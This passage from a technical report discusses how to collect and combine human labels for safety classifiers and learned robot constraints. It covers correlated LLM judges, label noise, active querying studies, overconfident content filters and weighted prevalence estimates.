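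Models also tend to make the same mistakes. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes carry roughly as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked a GPT, a Claude and a Grok model to choose the better of two replies. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation among the three models was 0.60, so they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68%. Adding weaker models that made different errors raised the majority's accuracy to 71%.

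*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli took the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing model families does not by itself make errors independent.

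Part of this correlation may come from faulty reference labels. If the "correct" answer is wrong, every good judge will appear to make the same mistake. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree with people mainly on texts that also divide people, which suggests that many of the models' apparent errors are disputes about unclear cases. Either way, agreement among three models is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges. A team with few human labels could use them to check a panel of models for shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues' methods for doing this use about 100 trusted labels.

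### What random errors cost

Random labelling errors make every label less informative. Count an unacceptable case as +1 and an acceptable one as −1, and suppose each label has a chance $\eta$ of being flipped. The average label of a truly unacceptable case is then $1-2\eta$ instead of 1. The signal is weaker but the random scatter is not, and scatter in an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The learner therefore needs more labels by a factor of about

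$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

If 20% of labels are flipped, this is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. A budget of 300 labels is then worth about 108 clean ones.

The same 300 judgements could instead provide three labels for each of 100 cases, with the majority deciding. Two or three of the three people must then be wrong to produce a wrong label:

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104$$

The labels are more accurate, but there are only a third as many.

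| Use of 300 judgements | Wrong labels | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 300 cases, one label each | 20% | 108 |
| 100 cases, three labels each | 10.4% | 63 |
| 60 cases, five labels each | 5.8% | 47 |

If new cases are free and errors are random, labeling more cases once is better than labeling fewer cases repeatedly. Repeated labeling is better when cases are scarce, as with robot failures. If only 100 cases exist, labeling each one three times instead of once makes the set worth 63 clean labels instead of 36.

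Label noise does more damage when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of cases are truly forbidden and 20% of labels are flipped. Only about 4% of the cases labeled "unacceptable" will then really be forbidden. Taking the majority of three labels for each case raises this to only 8%.

### When errors are not random

The calculation fails when many people make the same mistake, because more labels then make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose three quarters of annotators overlook the rule on piracy. A single label will be wrong 75% of the time, the majority of three will be wrong 84% of the time, and the majority of hundreds will almost always be wrong. If the annotators instead know the rule but think it is a bad one, the vote correctly reflects their view, and the dispute is about who should set the rule.

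A single label per case cannot show whether raters agree. For example, raters might all reject the same 20% of cases in one dataset, while in another each rater independently has a 20% chance of rejecting any case. With one label per case, about 20% of cases would be labeled unacceptable in either dataset. With three labels per case, the raters would be unanimous on every case in the first dataset but on only about 52% in the second.

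Repeated labels can also show whether the same people always dissent, whether disagreement is concentrated in one kind of case, and whether someone gives the same answer months later. Repeating some labels need not make the set much less informative. If 60 of the 300 judgements are used to label 20 cases three times each, and the other 240 to label one case each, the whole set is worth about 99 clean labels, compared with 108 if every case is labelled once. Twenty cases are too few to measure disagreement precisely, but they could reveal that most of the annotators have misread the question.

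### Ways of combining labels

The rule for combining labels affects what a model learns to forbid as much as the labels do. The table shows how likely a case is to be forbidden under each of four rules, depending on how many people in the population object to it.

| Share of people who object | One label | Majority of three | Any of three | Any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 14% | 40% |
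| 20% | 20% | 10% | 49% | 89% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 78% | 99% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 94% | over 99% |

Majority vote is simple and cancels out independent mistakes, but it also removes minority views. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority had called safe. A model trained only on majority labels gets no information about these objections. Majority vote is most defensible when the question has a factual answer, such as whether a quadcopter touched a table.

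Keeping the distribution of labels preserves this information. A model can learn to predict that 40% of people would object, and its developer can forbid severe harms when 10% would object and mild rudeness only when 70% would. But the distribution takes many judgements to measure. With 40 raters per case, a share near one half is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, and 300 judgements would cover only seven cases. The distribution also mixes mistakes with sincere objections, and someone still has to choose the threshold.

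Separate thresholds for different users make sense when the harm falls mainly on the user. For example, one person may want a drone to keep its distance, while another doesn't mind. Separate thresholds make less sense for instructions that could hurt a third party, because the person asking is not the one at risk. Thresholds for demographic groups are harder to justify, because average differences like those in the image study are too small to predict what an individual wants, and dividing 300 labels among 30 groups leaves only ten for each.

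Forbidding whatever any rater rejects reduces missed violations, which may be worthwhile if a single violation could be catastrophic. But the rule becomes stricter with every added rater. If each rater independently rejects 5% of harmless requests by mistake, ten raters will forbid about 40% of them. Oesterling and colleagues suggest a milder version, which adds the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority. One careless click then has less influence, because a rule has to fit a pattern in the group's labels. However, their method can only add prohibitions, so it would never correct a majority that forbids too much.

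Clearer written definitions are the best remedy for unclear instructions, and the only one of the five that lets people know in advance what is forbidden. They don't remove disagreement about values, because whoever writes the definition decides whose view prevails. They also leave gaps. For example, Berlin and Swanda's definition of hate speech did not cover genocide denial, and only one of four annotators flagged a request for an article claiming that the Armenian Genocide's death toll was inflated.

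Writing long definitions requires much of the work that learning from examples was supposed to avoid, but the two approaches can be combined. Berlin and Swanda look for conversations on which models disagree, ask a person to decide what the definition should say, and add that decision to it. If the person decides well and the models apply the decision correctly, it can settle every similar case, which may be a better use of a small budget than another hundred labels.

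## Trials and production reports on choosing which cases to label

Berlin and Swanda send people only the conversations on which models disagree, which is a simple form of active querying. Most systems of this kind run in a loop. Engineers train a model on the labels they have and use it to score a large pool of unlabelled cases. A selection rule then picks a batch, people label it, and the engineers retrain the model.

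The simplest selection rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases the model scores closest to 0.5 on a scale from 0 (certainly acceptable) to 1 (certainly unacceptable). Another rule is to train several models and pick the cases they label differently. Both rules can waste labels on near-duplicates, because a model that scores one question about killing weeds near 0.5 will probably score fifty others the same way. Diversity sampling avoids this by grouping similar cases and taking a few from each group. A more recent rule picks pairs of nearly identical cases that the model labels differently. Labelling both cases shows whether the boundary runs between them or the model has one of them wrong.

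### Requesting a particular demonstration from a robot's teacher

Safe demonstrations leave a constraint undetermined wherever no demonstrator had a reason to go near it. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the learner chooses where the next demonstration starts and ends, so that the best route has to pass the part of the boundary the learner is least sure about.

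The method represents the constraint as an unknown function $g$, which is positive inside the unsafe set and zero on its boundary. It estimates $g$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a best guess and a measure of uncertainty at every point. The engineer chooses a function $k(x,x')$ that describes how closely the values at two points should be related, usually less closely the farther apart they are. If $X$ is the set of points with data, $Y$ the values observed there and $\sigma^2$ the noise, the best guess and the variance at a new point $x$ are

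$$\mu(x) = k(x,X)\,[k(X,X)+\sigma^2 I]^{-1}\,Y$$

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,[k(X,X)+\sigma^2 I]^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

The second formula starts with the variance before any data are observed and subtracts the reduction due to nearby data. For example, with a single noiseless observation and $k = e^{-d^2/2}$ for points a distance $d$ apart, the variance is zero at the observed point, 0.63 one unit away and 0.98 two units away.

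Each round of the method has five steps:

1. The learner finds the moments in each demonstration when only the unknown constraint can have kept the path from being shorter. It concludes that $g$ is zero there and estimates in which direction the unsafe set lies.
2. It fits the Gaussian process to these points and draws several random functions from it, each a plausible version of the constraint.
3. On the boundary of each of these functions, it finds the point with the highest variance.
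4. It moves slightly from that point into the supposed unsafe set and draws a line parallel to the boundary. It then picks a start and a goal on this line, on opposite sides of the obstacle and as close together as it can while both are probably safe.
5. The demonstrator travels from the start to the goal by the shortest safe route, which should bend around the obstacle and touch it near the uncertain point. The learner adds this path to its data.

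The fourth step works where the obstacle bulges outwards, but a line at right angles to the boundary works better where the boundary curves inwards. The learner does not know the shape in advance, so it requests both kinds of demonstration.

Qiu and colleagues compared these requests with random ones in simulation. The table shows the share of test points the learner misclassified as safe or unsafe.

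| Simulated robot and obstacle | Random requests | Chosen requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first curved shape | 2.12% | 0.04% |
| Wheeled robot, second curved shape | 0.88% | 0% |
| Wheeled robot, third curved shape | 5.08% | 0.44% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass | 5.77% | 0.81% |
| Point moving in three dimensions | 2.76% | 0.86% |
| Point moving in two dimensions, rectangle | 3.08% | 2.38% |

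Chosen requests did better in every case, though only slightly for the rectangle. The percentage differences are small but matter more than they appear to, because most test points were easy and the errors occurred mainly near the obstacles' edges.

Qiu and colleagues also tested a robot arm with seven joints, in simulation and on real hardware. They report fewer errors than with random requests, but give no accuracy figure for the arm because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

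An optimisation program computed the demonstrations, so the experiments don't show how well people would respond to such requests. The method can also request an unsafe start, because it generally requires only a 55% chance that a start or goal is safe, and for some starts only 30%. This is harmless in a simulator, but a person with a real robot would have to notice the danger and decline. The method could also miss an obstacle entirely if none of the sampled functions has a boundary near it.

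### Labelling only the doubtful photographs

In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) used querying to train a model that checks photographs of roads, building sites and warehouses against safety rules. For each photograph and rule, the model classifies the scene as complying with the rule, violating it or being unrelated to it.

The program asks the model every question in two differently worded prompts. If the answers differ or the model's confidence is low, a person labels the case. Otherwise the model's answer becomes the training label, with less weight if the case does not resemble human-labelled cases with the same answer. The table compares the result after four rounds to that of a model trained entirely on human labels.

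| Setting | Human labels, all cases | Human labels, querying | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, querying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4,035 | 1,054 | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| Construction | 3,995 | 1,362 | 90.6% | 89.8% |
| Warehouse | 4,000 | 1,246 | 83.2% | 89.6% |

Querying saved between 66% and 74% of the labels and kept accuracy about the same in the first two settings. Each test had 500 cases, so the accuracy differences in those settings amount to two and four cases. Oddly, the warehouse model did better with fewer human labels, which may be due more to how the fully labelled model was trained than to querying.

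The main comparison did not include a model trained on the same number of human labels for randomly chosen cases. Such a model might have done equally well, especially if it had also used its own confident answers as labels. Accuracy is also a rough measure here. The rule was irrelevant in about 60% of cases and the scene violated it in only 16%, so a model could miss many violations and still score well.

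After the first round, adding short explanations from people raised accuracy from 85.6% to 90.4% for traffic, from 84.8% to 88.6% for construction and from 81.8% to 87.0% for warehouses. Explanations take longer to write than labels, but they can show which detail of the photograph matters.

### Finding rare violations in real traffic

The problem is harder for content filters because most of the text they screen is harmless. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 0.04% of prompts sampled from traffic at OpenAI involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. A random set of 500 prompts would probably include neither.

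Their system selects some cases at random, some with high scores for a kind of violation, and some with scores near 0.5. To test this mixture, the researchers started with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the model scored 500,000 samples of real traffic, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. The table shows how many of the labelled samples contained each kind of violation.

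| Kind of violation | Random selection | Mixed selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |

The ratio of 22 is imprecise because 0.03% of about 6,000 random labels is only about two examples. The overall result is much more reliable. About 40% of the selected samples contained some violation, compared with 3.4% of the random ones, and the filter improved more in every category with the selected samples.

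The experiment did not test the three selection methods separately, so picking high-scoring cases rather than uncertain ones may account for much of the gain. Picking high-scoring cases can find only violations that the model already partly recognises. Some categories still had very few examples after several rounds, and the researchers had a language model write more for people to label.

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, found much less benefit from selection. They trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, starting with 30 labelled comments and adding 50 in each of ten rounds. They tried two rules based on uncertainty and two based on diversity, and none reliably beat random selection. The best rule picked the comments with the most uncertain scores. With human labels, it improved the final F1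 score, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, by 0.002 to 0.026, depending on the language model.

The two results probably differ because the cases came from different pools. Hakimi and colleagues had already used a language model to reduce 278,000 comments to the 26,000 about immigration, and then favoured likely violations when choosing which comments people would label. Random selection could therefore find plenty of violations there, whereas it found hardly any in OpenAI's raw traffic. Selection seems to help most when violations are rare, and an inexpensive filter can provide much of that help before the labelling loop begins.

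### Google's few hundred expert labels

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google selected cases for an advertising filter. A language model first labels ads using a written description of the problem, such as a definition of clickbait. The program then groups the ads labeled clickbait and the ads labeled harmless separately, and finds where groups from the two sets overlap. It sends experts the most similar pairs with opposite labels from these overlaps, giving priority to pairs that represent more of the pool. Some of the expert labels are used for training and the rest for testing. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving.

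Krause and Chang compared models trained on about 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples with models trained on about 100,000 crowd labels. They measured agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Model and task | Crowd labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
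| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved considerably, while the smaller one did about as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000. No model came close to the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one.

The reduction in these experiments was 220-fold to 400-fold. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results. Pairs of experts rated the examples, so there were at least twice as many human judgements as examples.

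We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from choosing the cases well, because the labels also improved. The crowd's kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. The share of violations also rose from about 5% to 40%. To separate these effects, Google could have had experts label a few hundred random ads, or had the crowd label the selected ones. Krause and Chang found that a few hundred labels reliably beat the crowd's only when the kappa between labellers was above 0.8.

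The tests used ads that the same process had selected, so they measured performance on difficult cases near the boundary. A model could do well on these and still make unexpected mistakes on ordinary ads.

### Mistakes that the loop never asks about

Uncertainty sampling selects only the cases a classifier is unsure about for labeling, so it misses the mistakes the classifier makes with confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of an image classifier that confidently labels a white dog a cat because its training pictures did not represent such dogs.

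Such errors are common in content filters. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate filters in its comparison, had a high rate of wrong decisions made with more than 90% confidence. In the TikTok study, 2% to 14% of errors had this level of confidence when people supplied the training labels, compared with 11% to 30% when GPT-5.2 supplied them and 21% to 39% when Qwen3.5 did. In loops that use a model's own labels, like the one in the hazard study, the people who could correct errors may therefore miss more of them.

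Correcting a model's confidence scores does not necessarily improve the choice of which cases to label. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content filters and found all of them overconfident. A standard correction, which rescales all of a model's scores by one number, made its stated confidence 2.8 to 6 times more accurate. But the correction keeps the cases in the same order, so a system that selects the cases with the lowest confidence for labeling would still pick the same ones.

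Confidence is still useful. When Hu removed the least confident decisions, the error rate among the rest fell for every model, though by very different amounts. Relying on confidence is dangerous if no one ever checks the confident decisions.

Uncertainty estimates are least reliable on unfamiliar cases, where they matter most. In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the properties of materials, leaving out all compounds that contained a certain element. When they left out fluorine, the average error in one property was 0.036 on familiar compounds and 1.091 on those with fluorine. Corrections to the uncertainty estimates based on familiar compounds often failed on the new ones, and choosing new training data by the corrected estimates was generally no better than choosing at random. Chemistry is very different from content filtering, but Hu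 found a similar weakness in several specialised filters, which missed more violations outside the kinds of harm they were built to detect.

### Questions that people cannot answer reliably

The cases that confuse a model often confuse people too. In the TikTok study, two people agreed on only 56% to 69% of comments about the most contested topics, but on more than 90% of clear-cut ones. If disagreements are random errors and two people agree with probability $a$, the noise formula from the previous section makes one label worth

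$$(1-2\eta)^2 = 2a - 1$$

clean labels. A label on a contested topic is then worth between 0.12 and 0.38 of a clean one, while a label on a clear-cut topic is worth at least 0.8. A contested case would have to be several times as informative to justify the question.

Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested how much such errors damage uncertainty sampling on three public datasets of tables rather than text. With correct labels, the method improved accuracy, averaged over the course of learning, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. With up to 30% of labels wrong, it still did no worse than random selection on average. Even with correct labels, however, on one dataset it reduced the share of positive cases that the model detected at a fixed false-alarm rate, which would be a drawback for a filter that has to keep false alarms low.

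### Why selected cases give the wrong error rate

A loop that selects difficult or dangerous cases produces a sample very different from ordinary use. If 40% of the selected samples contain violations, that figure does not measure how common violations are across all traffic. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) showed in repeated trials that error rates calculated directly from such samples are biased, and that weighting each label according to how likely the program was to select that case removes the bias.

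Pinterest has used this kind of weighting every day for over a year, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report. Their program favours posts that many people saw and that a model considers risky. If post $i$ had $C_i$ views and a chance $p_i$ of selection in each draw, and $Y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated share of views that went to violations is

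$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

The program gives every post at least a small chance of selection. A loop that always takes the most uncertain cases can never select the others, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

Weighting removes the bias from the estimated violation rate, but the estimate can still vary widely from sample to sample. Suppose a model marks 1% of requests as risky, and violations make up 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The true violation rate is then about 0.3%. If a team labels 250 requests from each group, about 10% of its sample will be violations, and weighting brings the estimate back to 0.3% on average. But there is a 78% chance that the 250 low-risk requests contain no violations, in which case the estimate will be around 0.2%. A single violation among them would raise it to about 0.6%.

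Weighting does not correct labelling errors either. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content violates policy, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content roughly doubles the estimated violation rate.

### Dividing a budget of 500 labels

Suppose a team has a rough first version of a content filter, a large pool of unlabelled requests and enough money for 500 human labels. None of these studies compared ways of dividing such a budget, so the split below is a judgement.

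| Use | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate search for new dangers | 150 | Find kinds of mistake that the filter makes with confidence |
| Queries near the boundary | 200 | Work out where acceptable requests end |
| Random checks | 150 | Estimate how often the filter is wrong in ordinary use |

People should search for the filter's mistakes before querying begins, because querying refines a boundary much better than it discovers one, as Dasgupta's interval example showed. They could write five requests for each of 30 kinds of case, including other languages, tasks for agents and harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. If the filter gets half of the requests of some kind wrong, there is a 97% chance that it will get at least one of the five wrong. OpenAI's testers found by such a search that their filter gave high hate scores to text containing the symbol "#". It also reacted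 to the word "black" in harmless text, although it was meant to let "I hate black cats!" pass.

A team that finds a new kind of violation in a search may be able to act on it without immediately retraining the filter. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) retrieve relevant examples and add them to the model's prompt, which lets Google act on new violations within days.

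The boundary queries could be four rounds of 25 pairs, where the two cases in each pair have similar wording but opposite predictions. Spreading the pairs over many topics would keep one confusing topic from using up the budget. If labellers find a pair too ambiguous, the team should clarify the rule instead of buying more votes.

The team should keep the random checks out of training, because a filter's performance on its training cases is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. If all 150 decisions are correct, the overall error rate is probably below 2%. These checks mostly test for false alarms. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, there is an 86% chance that the 150 contain none. A team more worried about missed violations could draw more of these cases from risky requests, as Pinterest does, if it records each request's chance of being selected and never sets that chance to zero.

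The split should depend on the circumstances. If violations are already common in the pool, random training labels may work almost as well as boundary queries, as they did in the TikTok study. If a single missed violation could be catastrophic, the search should get more than 150 labels. If a language model can label ordinary cases well, people can do more of the checking. GPT-5.2 labelled the TikTok pool for $28. On three of the four language models, its labels produced better classifiers than 3,800 human labels costing $316, though the researchers still needed human labels to find this out.
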